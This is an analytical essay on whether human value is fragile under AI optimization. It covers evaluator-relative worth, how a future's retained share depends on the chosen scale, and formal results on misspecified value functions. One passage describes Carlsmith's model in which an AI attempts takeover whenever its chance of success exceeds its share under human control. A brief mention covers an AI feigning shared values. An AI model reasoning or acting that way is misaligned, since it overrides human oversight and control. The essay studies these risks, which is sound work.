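A similar thing happens if B cares only about preventing suffering. Even if A's favorite future is worth no more to B than a random universe, B may be quite content with a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks, as long as nothing in it suffers. If A wants a universe full of bliss, it won't be content with the lifeless one that B might choose. B's contentment depends on A's plans not involving much suffering, so it wouldn't survive an optimizer that ran on miserable workers. (The retained share can't express this case, because it counts extinction as zero, and B may think that no future is better than extinction.)

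One agent may also care how things go by the other's values. Carlsmith calls this niceness, and notes that A might be nice to B without B being nice to A. The effects of niceness are less simple than they look. In an invented example, A's projects receive a fraction *a* of all resources, B's receive the rest, *b*, and B cares only about *b*.

| A's values | Resources A gives to B's projects | $s_B(A)$ | $s_A(B)$ |
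|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7*a* + 0.3*b* | none | 0% | 43% |
| 0.7√*a* + 0.3√*b* | 16% | 16% | 39% |

In the top row, A puts 30% of its weight on B's values, but B gets nothing because each unit of resources adds more to A's total when A spends it on its own projects. In the bottom row, extra resources matter less to A the more a project already has, so A shares some with B. This fits Carlsmith's remark that niceness works especially well when an agent's other values are fairly easy to satisfy. In both rows, A would find a future controlled by B far from worthless, because A is glad to see B succeed. Caring about other agents therefore makes losing control to them less of a disaster, even if they would get nothing from an agent that cares about them and wins.

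### Jones, Smith and Mount Everest

On the two-agent view, "this future is nearly worthless" is *evaluator-relative*, meaning it is neither true nor false until someone names an evaluator. "Nearly worthless by B's values" is true or false as it stands, and A can agree with it.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen uses a similar phrase for something else. In "Rights and Agency" (1982) and "Evaluator Relativity and Consequential Evaluation" (1983), he discusses moralities in which acts are judged by their consequences, but the ranking of consequences depends on who is doing the ranking. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, gives the example of two fathers, Jones and Smith. Under such a morality, Jones might have to give more weight to the welfare of his son Tommy, and Smith to that of his son John. If Tommy breaks his leg, the outcome is worse from Jones's position than from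 Smith's.

Sen doesn't regard this as mere subjectivity. He compares it to the view of Mount Everest, which may be beautiful from five miles to the south and not from five miles to the east. Anyone who stands in the right place can check either claim. What we observe always depends on where we are, so in *Objectivity and Position*, Sen (1992) asks which features of an observer an objective judgement must not depend on. He has also argued for what he calls authorship invariance, roughly the requirement that a judgement about how things are from a given position shouldn't depend on who makes it. Sen thinks moral values can depend on position and still be objective because they can meet this requirement.

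The fragility relation meets this condition too, since a human and a paperclip maximizer can both work out how much a future is worth by human values and should get the same answer. But Jones and Smith differ only in their positions. They would exchange rankings if they exchanged sons, because under a single morality every father should favor his own child. A paperclip maximizer that exchanged places with a human would still want paperclips. Regan notes that Sen's formal definition also covers a theory under which Jones should value wilderness and Smith should ignore it, for no reason to do with either of them. That theory is closer to the fragility case. Regan objects that it is arbitrary, but the objection doesn't apply to the two-agent claim, which is about what A and B value, not what they ought to value.

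A test from Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, shows another difference. Thomas asks whether we can systematically convert judgements made from one point of view into judgements made from another. If we can, he thinks, the perspective affects only our access to the facts. For example, physicists' measurements depend on a frame of reference, which is compatible with realism about what they measure. Given the rule about fathers and the facts about who is whose son, we can convert Jones's ranking into Smith's. No such rule converts a future's worth by human values into its worth by a paperclip maximizer's. We would have to look up the second value function and start again, so the two scores give us no reason to believe that they measure a single worth.

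### Can a relation tell anyone what to do?

Regan's main objection to Sen's theory is that it doesn't explain why people should act as it says. Jones helps Tommy because this has good consequences from Jones's point of view. Regan asks why Jones chose that point of view when the consequences were bad from Smith's, and Jones can only answer that it is his own.

Regan doesn't think this is enough. On Sen's theory, when Jones calls the broken leg terrible, he means that it is terrible from the position of Tommy's father. Smith can truly say the same thing, and Jones can truly say that it is less terrible from someone else's position. Nothing in the content of these judgements attaches Jones to one position. He occupies the father's position empirically, because he is Tommy's father, but Regan argues that he doesn't occupy it *evaluatively*, because nothing requires him to give it special prominence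 when he evaluates things. People can find Everest beautiful from where they stand without thinking this better than its being beautiful from somewhere else, but acting on one moral point of view means preferring it to the others. Regan admits that this objection is weaker than his objections to other readings of Sen, and he doesn't claim to have shown that the idea of goodness from a point of view is incoherent.

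A similar objection applies to fragility. If Future B retains 1% by the original values and 100% by the changed ones, and there is no further standard for choosing between them, it seems nobody can use the two figures to decide which future to bring about.

The reply is that agents already have a place in the relation. People who care about novelty can object to its disappearance without a further reason to prefer their own point of view. The relation describes what will happen to something they care about, and their caring gives them the motive. This reply works better here than it did for Jones. Sen's theory was supposed to explain what Jones should do by the goodness of the consequences, so it had to include a reason for him to use one ranking rather than another. The two-agent claim is not meant to provide such an explanation. An agent also evaluatively occupies its own values, since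 it uses them to evaluate things.

Carlsmith applies the relation to an AI's choices as well as ours. Suppose an AI can leave humans in charge and get a share *s* of what it wants, or try to take over and succeed with probability *p*. If failure is worth nothing to it and it has no scruples about trying, it will try whenever *p* is greater than *s*. If human values are fragile by the AI's standard and *s* is 2%, it will try even with a 5% chance of success. If *s* is 60%, it will try only if its chance is above 60%. When the AI is almost certain to succeed, fragility hardly matters, because even an AI that would get 99% under human control can gain the last 1% by taking over. Humans and AIs can both reason this way without believing that their own values are the true ones.

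But the reply explains how agents will act and can't show that they are right to. It also doesn't help someone who hasn't decided which values are theirs, and it allows conflict that a shared standard would avoid. Regan notes that under Sen's kind of theory, if Jones asks which child he should help, Smith may have to advise him to help Smith's son John, though Smith knows that under the theory Jones should help his own son Tommy. Each father may also help his own son when he could have done more for the other's, which leaves both boys worse off. Agents with different values face the same temptations, and they may both end up with less if they can't make a binding agreement.

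### Truth that depends on who is judging

People rarely add "by human values" when they call a future worthless. One suggestion is that "good" and "worthless" work like the word "I", and refer to the values of whoever is speaking. Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, argues against this. In his example, Franz says that it is worse for him to commit one murder than for Hans and Jens to commit one each. Hans and Jens each make the same claim about their own case. If "worse" refers to the speaker's own values, all three can be right, but Schroeder thinks they plainly contradict one another.

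He also shows that a general principle can change its meaning when what the word refers to depends on the speaker. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, but it doesn't follow that everyone is here now. Similarly, if "the best future" means the best by the speaker's values, a human who says that everyone may bring about the best future is permitting a paperclip maximizer to bring about the future that is best by the human's values, not to make paperclips.

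Schroeder distinguishes what is good *for* someone from this proposed idea of what is good *relative to* them. A paperclip maximizer that feels nothing may not benefit from a galaxy of paperclips, even though the galaxy scores 100% by its values.

The philosopher John MacFarlane offers a different account in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), on which some claims are true or false only relative to the person assessing them, who may not be the speaker. If one person says that liquorice is tasty and another denies it, they really do disagree about the same claim, but each is right as assessed by their own tastes. Andy Egan applies a related idea to value in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012). He starts from theories like Lewis's, on which values are what we are disposed to respond to in a certain way. These theories run into trouble if people's dispositions differ, so Egan lets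 what counts as valuable depend on the dispositions of the person making the judgement.

The accounts differ when someone's values change. Suppose a person calls Future B worthless and later stops caring about novelty. If "worthless" referred to the values she had when she spoke, what she said remains true, and she can still say so. On MacFarlane's view, she has to assess the earlier claim by her present values, so she should retract it as false. Her earlier self would likewise have called her later opinion false. His theory preserves the disagreement between her earlier and later selves, which seems right, and provides no neutral position from which to settle it.

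The two-agent claim doesn't depend on any of this. "A future optimized for A's values would be nearly worthless by B's" specifies whose values are the standard, so its truth doesn't vary with who assesses it. Both a realist and someone who thinks moral claims only express attitudes can accept it. Assessor-relative truth matters for the unqualified phrase in Yudkowsky's essay, "almost nothing of worth", though he rejects relativism and takes "worth" to refer to one fixed function. Even there, a theory of what makes such a claim true isn't enough to determine how much worth is lost. *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value* (2021), a reply to Daan Evers, argues that relativists must stop treating evaluative language as a way of representing facts, and that once they do, relativism has no distinctive advantage over its rivals. If that is correct, a defender of the fragility claim has little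 to gain by adopting relativism.

### When nobody's values reach far enough

The two-agent claim assumes that A and B each have a value function that covers every possible future. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay questions this assumption. Goodhart's law causes harm where an approximation stops working, so the commenter concludes that we need to distinguish A's values according to A from A's values according to B, because the two agents may have very different ideas of what would satisfy A in an extreme situation. In the hardest version of the problem, there may be no privileged answer to what "A's values, according to A" means in such a situation.

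Suppose that everything A has ever judged lies between 0 and 1 on some scale, perhaps the degree to which people share one another's thoughts. Within that range, A has always thought that more is better. Here are two ways to extend A's values beyond it:

$$u_1(x) = x \qquad\qquad u_2(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \le 1 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 1 \end{cases}$$

Both functions fit every judgement that A has made. If technology makes it possible to reach *x* = 100, the first function scores that future at 100 and the second at −98. An optimizer using the first would go straight to 100, and one using the second would stop at 1. If B is a machine trying to do what A wants, it has to extend A's values somehow, and A's past judgements can't show that B has chosen the wrong way.

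If we asked A, the answer might depend on how we described the future or which cases A considered first. The same problems arose in choosing a way to reflect. A has also never had to form a view about *x* = 100, so asking may create a preference where there was none.

If there is no fact about how A's values extend, $s_B(A)$ may have no definite value, because there is no single future that A would choose. If there is also no fact about how B's values extend, there is no single score for B to give a future either. This matters little for some futures, such as a galaxy of paperclips, which any plausible extension of human values would presumably score low. But the argument for fragility relies on extreme optimization finding strange futures that nobody has considered, and our values are least likely to determine a score for those. The same doubt applies to judging by the original values without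 reflection. It doesn't apply to the realist's standard, which covers every possible future whether or not anyone has thought about it, though our knowledge of that standard would still come from judging familiar cases.

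## What "almost nothing of worth" measures

How much of the attainable worth a future keeps depends on the point we count from as well as on who evaluates it. Suppose everyone agrees to judge by the original values, and by those values one future scores 60 and the best possible future scores 100. If we count from 0, the first future keeps 60%. If we count from a future that scores 50, perhaps one in which the world carries on much as it is, the first future keeps 20%, because it covers 10 of the 50 points between that future and the best one. If we count from 59, it keeps about 2%, even though the evaluator's preferences are the same in all three cases.

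### Choosing a zero and a unit

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares length with temperature. If your arm is four times as long as your pencil in centimetres, it is also four times as long in inches. But as the chapter *Preference* points out, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so doubling the number on one scale doesn't double it on the other.

Value functions, like temperature scales, can be rescaled without changing the ratio between two differences. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice as large a change as warming from 10 to 15, and it still is in Fahrenheit. The retained share is a ratio of this kind, so it has a meaning once we have chosen one future to count as nothing and another to count as everything. The evaluator's preferences don't determine either choice.

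Economists usually construct such scales from preferences between gambles. Suppes and Winet, in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, instead used judgements about how much better one thing is than another. Their scale was also unique only up to a linear transformation, so the freedom to choose a zero and a unit doesn't come from the gambles.

Moorhouse and MacAskill choose near-term extinction as 0 and the best feasible future as 1 in *No Easy Eutopia*. The worth of any other future F is then the probability *p* at which the evaluator finds these two prospects equally good:

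$$F \text{ for certain} \quad \sim \quad \text{the best future with probability } p, \text{ extinction with probability } 1-p$$

So a future retains 1% of the best future's value if having it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 1% chance of the best future and a 99% chance of extinction. If the fragility claim means that slightly wrong values would produce such a future, then people with the original values should prefer a gamble with a 5% chance of the best future and a 95% chance of extinction.

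On this reading, the different answers in the opening example don't contradict each other. A future worth 60 is as good as a 60% chance of the best future with a fallback worth 0, or a 20% chance of the best future with a fallback worth 50.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a gamble can be better in this sense without being right to take, since it may be wrong to risk other people's lives. Their method also requires an evaluator who can compare any two prospects consistently. They set aside views that treat some futures as incomparable, although they don't consider such views unreasonable.

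Even extinction doesn't give the scale a precise zero. A commenter on the authors' summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, points out that a violent extinction would be worse than nothing and a pleasant decline over a billion years much better. The reply concedes that the zero has to be a very specific outcome, and at least a near-term one. The top of the scale has a similar problem. The essay defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and the commenter wonders whether anything important happens in the last 0.01%. If it does, some futures could score far above 1.

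### How small flaws multiply

*No Easy Eutopia* is mainly about how many of the futures humanity might reach would achieve most of the value possible. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like, with very little suffering among animals or artificial minds. The authors reject the intuition that a guarantee of this future would be much better than a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. That intuition implies that the common-sense utopia is worth well over 10% as much as the best future.

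Part of their case is that a future can have serious flaws that its inhabitants don't notice. It might contain far fewer people than it could, and nobody living in it would miss the others. It might treat digital minds as property. Someone who valued knowledge and friendship for their own sake could find a future of blissful machines almost worthless. But if only pleasant experience matters, a future of friendship and learning might waste most of its resources. They argue that most of these questions have no safe answer that every reasonable moral view would accept.

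The essay suggests that worth may be a product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If a future scores 0.8 out of 1 on each of ten factors, the product is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11% of the maximum, even though no factor is missing and no single score looks alarming. In Yudkowsky's examples, by contrast, one missing component ruins everything else. The product model covers those cases too, because one score near zero brings down the whole product. The essay gives six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to about 0.02.

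In another version of the model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the product averages about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034. The best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, scores about 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures reach half that score.

These results depend on treating the factors as independent. If wiser institutions improved all of them together, good futures would be much more common. The results also depend on multiplying the scores, since averaging ten scores of 0.8 would give 80%.

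Multiplication also brings back the problem of where to set zero, now for every factor. Suppose we score freedom from 0 for total slavery to 1 for perfect freedom, and a future scores 0.8. Someone might think that no life is worth anything below a score of 0.6. If they set zero there, the same future scores 0.5, because 0.8 is halfway from 0.6 to 1. If we rescale all ten factors this way, each from 0.8 to 0.5, their product falls from 11% to 0.1%. We therefore can't use the model to judge how fragile value is until we have decided, for each factor, how little of it would make everything else worthless.

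### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* to the extent that it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best, and *easygoing* if it counts a wide range. To test a view, they consider the futures that are likely if humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A view is fussy if very few of these futures, perhaps less than 1%, achieve half of the possible worth. (Whether people would in fact aim for the best is a separate question, which they leave to a companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise*.)

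Being fussy differs from having fragile values because fussiness concerns what usually happens when nobody is aiming at the best, while the fragility claim concerns what happens when a powerful optimizer aims at something close to it. In the earlier example, an optimizer that put slightly too much weight on joy and too little on novelty still kept 96% of the attainable worth, though a randomly chosen future might have kept very little. Conversely, an evaluator who is easy to please can still find no worth in a galaxy of paperclips.

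Whether an outcome has almost no worth depends largely on how the evaluator values additional resources. Suppose a fraction *r* of resources goes to exactly what the evaluator values, and the rest goes to things it neither likes nor dislikes. A linear evaluator's score is *r*. Another evaluator's score might be *r*/(*r* + 0.01), which rises quickly at first and then levels off.

| Resources going to what the evaluator values | Retained share, linear | Retained share, levelling off |
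|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | about 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% |
| all | 100% | 100% |

If 1% of the universe goes to what these evaluators care about, the linear one loses almost all the value it could have had, but the other still gets half of its maximum. If the optimizer uses everything for paperclips, as in the top row, both evaluators get nothing.

The linear evaluator is fussy about scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible worth. The linear evaluator may also be fussy about how people use resources. If each region of space adds its worth independently, then some arrangement of matter produces the most worth per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. Moorhouse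 and MacAskill think this arrangement is probably far better than nearly all others. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt that he would have.

The authors argue that most evaluators whose scores level off are also fussy, though they look more easygoing. In one version, the score levels off as the total worth of the universe grows. If alien civilizations have already produced a thousand times more worth than humanity ever could, humanity can move the total only a short way along a nearly flat curve, and a short piece of a curve is almost a straight line. The first 1% of humanity's possible contribution then adds about 1% of what the whole contribution would add to the score, as it does for the linear evaluator.

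To avoid this, an evaluator could apply the curve only to the difference humanity makes. It must then decide how to combine good things with bad ones. Suppose half of all resources go to things it values and 1% to things it hates. If it subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the curve, it retains 99%. If it applies the curve to each separately and then subtracts, it retains only 49%, because the first 1% of bad things counts for so much. The second method can be extremely demanding. If a common-sense utopia around one star gets an evaluator halfway to its upper limit, a single star's worth of bad things among $10^{22}$ stars would prevent a mostly-great future.

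Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that the remaining evaluators, which subtract bad from good first, are easygoing, but consider them implausible. On these views, if good and bad things exactly cancelled out across millions of galaxies, adding one common-sense utopia around one star would take the future from no better than extinction to mostly great. These views may also favor extinction, since the good is limited but the bad may not be. In the comments on the summary, one reader proposes multiplying average welfare by a number that levels off as the population grows, so that one extra star hardly matters. According to the reply, this does avoid the sudden jump, but extinction would probably still have a very positive value.

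### Does the argument succeed?

"No Easy Eutopia" rejects easygoing views because they have implausible implications. That gives a realist reason to doubt that any of them is the true standard. But if we judge by the original values as they stand, the standard is what people actually care about, even if a philosopher finds it untidy. On the gamble method, an evaluator's preferences between gambles determine the scores. If people really prefer a common-sense utopia to a 10% chance of the best future, then by their values it is worth more than 10% of the best future, and there seems to be nothing for them to be mistaken about.

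Moorhouse and MacAskill could reply that people find it hard to grasp the difference between one inhabited star and billions of galaxies, and that they might change their minds if they grasped it. This may be true, but the reply replaces people's original values with reflected ones. People may also dislike the gamble because they think it wrong to risk everyone's lives, in which case their dislike would be weak evidence of how good they think the outcomes are.

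It is also uncertain whether the best use of resources is far better than the others. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later paper also from Forethought, considers whether the best uses are at least about a thousand times better than the average of other likely, positive uses. It warns against inferring this from the fact that nearly all *possible* arrangements of matter are worthless. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter also aren't working cars, yet General Motors reliably makes cars. The best uses should be compared with what future civilizations are likely to do.

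The evidence is mixed on whether pleasure can be far more intense than anything we have known. In one survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. However, our sensations of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same, which would make extreme peaks harder to reach. *Beyond Existential Risk* also asks readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best possible experience, followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. If you prefer the ten years, or aren't sure, you probably don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best you have known. But you might just be unable to imagine it, and the paper remains agnostic on the question.

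*No Easy Eutopia* claims that uncertainty strengthens the case for fussiness, because a small chance that some uses are enormously better raises their expected worth. The later paper finds a problem with this reasoning. If a small chance that the best use is a thousand times better can dominate the calculation, a somewhat smaller chance that it is a hundred thousand times better can dominate it even more. This step can be repeated without end, so the expected worth of the best use may not be finite.

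The future could go reasonably well even by a very fussy evaluator's standard if several groups divided up the universe. *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that some groups might pursue what is best while others don't, which could leave a linear evaluator with, say, 30% of the possible worth. That future would be well short of mostly great, but not close to worthless.

Someone who isn't sure which kind of evaluator they are might average the scores from different views. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which one view scores common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and two others score it at 0.8. With equal confidence in each, the average is about 53%. But they call this method arbitrary because it faces the familiar problem of comparing percentages across moral theories. They also note that around the 1920s astronomers began to learn that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion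 times larger than previously thought. Under this method, anyone who learned this should have cut the linear view's weight to less than a billionth of what it was. It would be odd for a view on which scale matters to lose nearly all its influence because the affectable universe turned out to be larger.

### A tiny fraction and a barren future

For a linear evaluator, the same astronomical discovery would also have reduced the retained share of nearly every future confined to our own galaxy, though nobody living in those futures would have been worse off. So a small share can mean that a future is bad, or only that something vastly larger was possible.

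Suppose each of $10^{22}$ stars could support one common-sense utopia and nothing better is possible. We can keep extinction as zero and compare two choices of unit.

| Future | Share of the best, linear | Measured in common-sense utopias |
|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia | $10^{-22}$ | 1 |
| A billionth of all stars with a common-sense utopia | $10^{-9}$ | ten trillion |
| Paperclips and no minds | 0 | 0 |

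All three futures are worth almost nothing by the first measure, but only the paperclips are by the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept the difference and say many futures that fall far short of the best would still be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". The joy in them would be as real as in a smaller universe. Whether a future is barren depends on how it compares with something familiar, such as one good life or a happy planet, rather than with the best use of every galaxy.

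The two measures nearly agree for an evaluator that levels off early. If it gives common-sense utopia 80% of the best possible score, a future that retains 1% of the best possible score is worth an eightieth of a common-sense utopia, which is poor on both measures. For a linear evaluator, the two measures can differ by a factor of $10^{22}$.

Yudkowsky's claim needs the stronger reading, on which the future is barren. In *Value is Fragile* he writes that the future "becomes null" and ends up as something "whose loss you wouldn't mourn". The weaker reading, on which the future has only a tiny fraction of the possible worth, doesn't fit this description, because that fraction could include a hundred billion happy people, and anyone would mourn them. The weaker reading might still be enough for his practical advice not to let go of the steering wheel, since a linear evaluator who let go could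 lose nearly everything attainable.

The product model therefore supports his claim less than it seems to. If the best possible future spans billions of galaxies, a future with 11% of its value could still be magnificent. For a future to contain almost nothing of worth, some factor has to fall almost to zero, as it might if no conscious beings were left.

Endless repetition is a harder case. Suppose a linear evaluator thinks that a blissful moment repeated forever is worth a millionth as much, per star, as a common-sense utopia. If the repetition fills all $10^{22}$ stars, the future has only a millionth of the worth it could have had, but it is still worth as much as $10^{16}$ common-sense utopias. To call that future barren, Yudkowsky would have to say that the repetitions add practically nothing, however many there are. Someone who thinks each happy moment counts for a little, even if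 it has happened before, could agree that nearly all the attainable worth was lost and still be very glad that the future existed.

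## What the proofs show, and by whose standard

The fragility claim is about values that are *slightly* wrong, so it needs a measure of how far apart two sets of values are, as well as a measure of what a future is worth. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that Yudkowsky's examples are weak evidence about small errors. Leaving out boredom sets a whole component of human value to zero. She compares this to leaving the nose off a face, and doubts that a system trained on a lot of data would make that kind of mistake. She says she can't describe a slight difference that would be catastrophic, and asks whether it would really be a moral disaster if an AI valued satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy.

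She also argues that some distance must be acceptable. People probably differ somewhat in their values even after long reflection, so human values are a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, a future it shaped should be no worse for you, on average, than one shaped by other humans. She allows that in some directions any error might be catastrophic. We need to know how close an AI's values will be and how close they have to be, and nobody knows the second.

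One reply is that fragility measures how much the worth of the outcome changes when the values change by a certain amount, given a particular system acting on them. A ruthless maximizer and a more moderate system could act on the same flawed values and produce very different futures. So people who argue about whether value is fragile may be imagining different systems or different errors. Another proposal is to set the system aside and ask under which *distance metrics*, or rules for measuring how far apart two things are, value is fragile.

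Whether two sets of values are only "slightly different" depends heavily on the rule used to measure the difference. Deleting one item, such as variety, from a list of a hundred things people value changes the list by 1%, but it may change the score of every repetitive future. Raising the score of a single dreadful world is a huge change for that world but a negligible one when averaged over all worlds. Choosing the rule therefore requires a standard too, and it isn't obvious whose to use, since futures that seem similar to people may be very different in the concepts an AI uses.

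### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the kind of error in Yudkowsky's examples. In its model, the world has *L* attributes, people want more of each, and limited resources force trade-offs. A robot receives a proxy for the human value function, but the proxy mentions only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. If the robot settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, so the state wouldn't be final.

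The main example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because well-being is very hard to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, total utility rises, levels off and then falls.

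If no attribute can fall below zero, the best result is 5 of each, or 20 in total. A system that weights revenue and engagement equally ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. That result may be worse than the starting point, but it is 71% of the best total.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be as large as you like, under two conditions. One is that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The other, which they call compactness, is roughly that anyone who keeps trading one attribute for another eventually runs out of resources or loses utility.

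Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. In one example, people care equally about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, which can't be negative and are limited by resources to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has about 3.32 of each, totaling 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty. This leaves the world worse off if it started with 3 of each, but slightly better off if it started with 2 of each. The improvement is possible even though compactness holds, because beauty can't fall below zero. Compactness also rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value, yet a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

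Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best state contains more than the minimum of some feature the proxy omits. Optimizing the proxy then can't reach a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the present. Optimizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now. Neth finds both conditions plausible because our world is at least somewhat well-rounded.

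Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank. Neth counts this as an advantage, since you can accept either condition without believing in precise amounts of value. But for the same reason, neither condition determines how much value is lost. The same ranking is compatible with a loss of 1% or 99%. In the example of happiness and beauty, the optimizer still keeps 64% of the best total. Showing that almost nothing remains also requires something like the earlier assumption that joy without novelty is worthless.

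Neth's "true utility" can stand for moral, aesthetic or prudential value, and the mathematics is the same for each. The results therefore apply to any evaluator whose values fit the conditions, but we can't use them to choose an evaluator.

### Values that pass a test

In the model of Cross and colleagues, researchers can't make an agent's value function *g* identical to the human value function *f*, but they can guarantee that it passes a similarity test. They then deploy the agent, and its power grows without limit. A function *g* is *η-catastrophic* for *f* if the expected value of *f* eventually falls to *η* or approaches a level no higher than *η*. This must happen for every kind of optimizer and every set of starting probabilities, so a single exception disqualifies *g*. The function *g* is simply *catastrophic* if *f* goes to its lowest possible value.

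The simplest version has a finite set *X* of possible states. Both functions score states from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). The test allows *f* and *g* to disagree on at most a fraction *β* of states. If humans consider no state perfect and don't score them all equally, a catastrophic function can pass as soon as the test allows one disagreement, because it can give the worst state a score of 1 and agree with humans about every other state.

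If humans do consider some states perfect, this isn't enough, because an optimizer might pick one of those instead. The catastrophic function must also lower its score for every perfect state. So if *f* takes at least three different values, a catastrophic function can pass the test exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{\text{number of perfect states} + 1}{\text{number of states}}.$$

If none of 1,000 states is perfect, a function can be catastrophic while differing from human values on as little as 0.1% of them. If 50 are perfect, it must differ on at least 5.1%, so people are safer when they count more states as perfect.

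Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction. Two trains approach, and an agent sets one switch for each.

| Setting | What happens | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ab | only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ba | only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| bb | both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with humans about three of the four settings, but it will still crash the trains. This result depends partly on the scale. Humans score their favourite setting at 0.9 rather than 1. If we stretched their scale to give that setting a 1, their preferences would stay the same, but a catastrophic function would have to disagree with them about two settings instead of one.

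A second version treats each possible world as a point in a high-dimensional cube. Value functions are continuous, and each one assigns 1 to its best world and 0 to its worst. The researchers choose a probability density for sampling worlds, and the test requires that *f* and *g* differ by more than *α* with probability below *β*. Some catastrophic function passes this test however small *α* and *β* are.

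One such function is *f* with its top and bottom slightly flattened, so that no world scores exactly 1 or 0, and with a narrow spike and a narrow dip added. The spike rises to 1 at a world humans score 0, and the dip falls to 0 somewhere else, so the function still uses the whole scale. The flattening stays within the tolerance *α*, and the spike and dip can be narrow enough to keep the chance of a larger disagreement below *β*. A powerful enough optimizer will end up at the top of the spike.

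A spike can have a tiny volume without being narrow in every dimension. Suppose a world has twenty features and the spike covers half the possible range of each. If the researchers sample worlds evenly, fewer than one in a million will fall inside the spike. A stricter test doesn't help for long if power keeps growing. In the earlier Boltzmann example, the freakish state reached even odds at a power of about 23. If it had started out another million times less likely, it would have reached even odds at only about 46.

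If the test instead limited the largest gap between the two functions, the loss could be at most twice that gap. The spike barely affects the average gap across worlds, but it makes the largest gap enormous. Applying such a test, however, would require knowing how an agent scores every possible world, including those nobody has thought of.

In the last version, the agent cares about every attribute that humans care about and differs only in how it trades them off. Such an agent always ends up on the *frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible amounts of each attribute are bounded, an η-catastrophic function of this kind exists exactly when humans value some state on the frontier at η or less. In their example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may still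 prefer to serve as many meals as possible and ignore satisfaction.

The size of the loss depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose humans value 2*a* + *b* and the agent values *a* + 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are amounts of two attributes. If the two amounts must total ten, humans would choose all *a*, worth 20 to them, and the agent would choose all *b*, worth only 10 to humans. But if the limit is $a^2 + b^2 \le 100$, both would choose a mixture, and the agent's choice would give humans 80% of their best possible score. Even the worst point on that frontier would give them 45%. Cross and colleagues consider total catastrophe possible in this version, but say it requires a rather unnatural set of possible states.

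### From possible to probable

These proofs show that catastrophic functions can pass the tests, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say this too, and add that their function with the spike isn't particularly natural. Under a strict test, they expect the most natural functions to be well aligned with humanity.

To say how likely a catastrophe is, we would need a probability for each value function that training might produce. We could give simpler functions higher probabilities, because trained models tend to learn simple patterns. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and we can make any given function as probable or improbable as we like by choosing a suitable language. The paper concludes that we would need stronger assumptions about how training works.

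Grace offers some evidence that errors will be small. She suggests that if people also learn their values largely from examples, an AI's errors might be about as large as the differences between people, and that more data should shrink those errors. She makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to share our values, since its real values could be almost anything. Her evidence from pictures of faces also has the limit Carlsmith illustrated with cat pictures, because drawing an ordinary face isn't extreme optimization.

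The kind of optimizer also matters. Cross and colleagues recommend considering designs such as the quantilizer, which picks an option from some top fraction instead of the best one. Suppose a quantilizer picks at random from the top 10% of worlds by its own values, and a catastrophic spike covers 0.1% of all worlds. Its chance of landing on the spike is at most 1%, whereas an unlimited maximizer with the same value function is certain to land on it.

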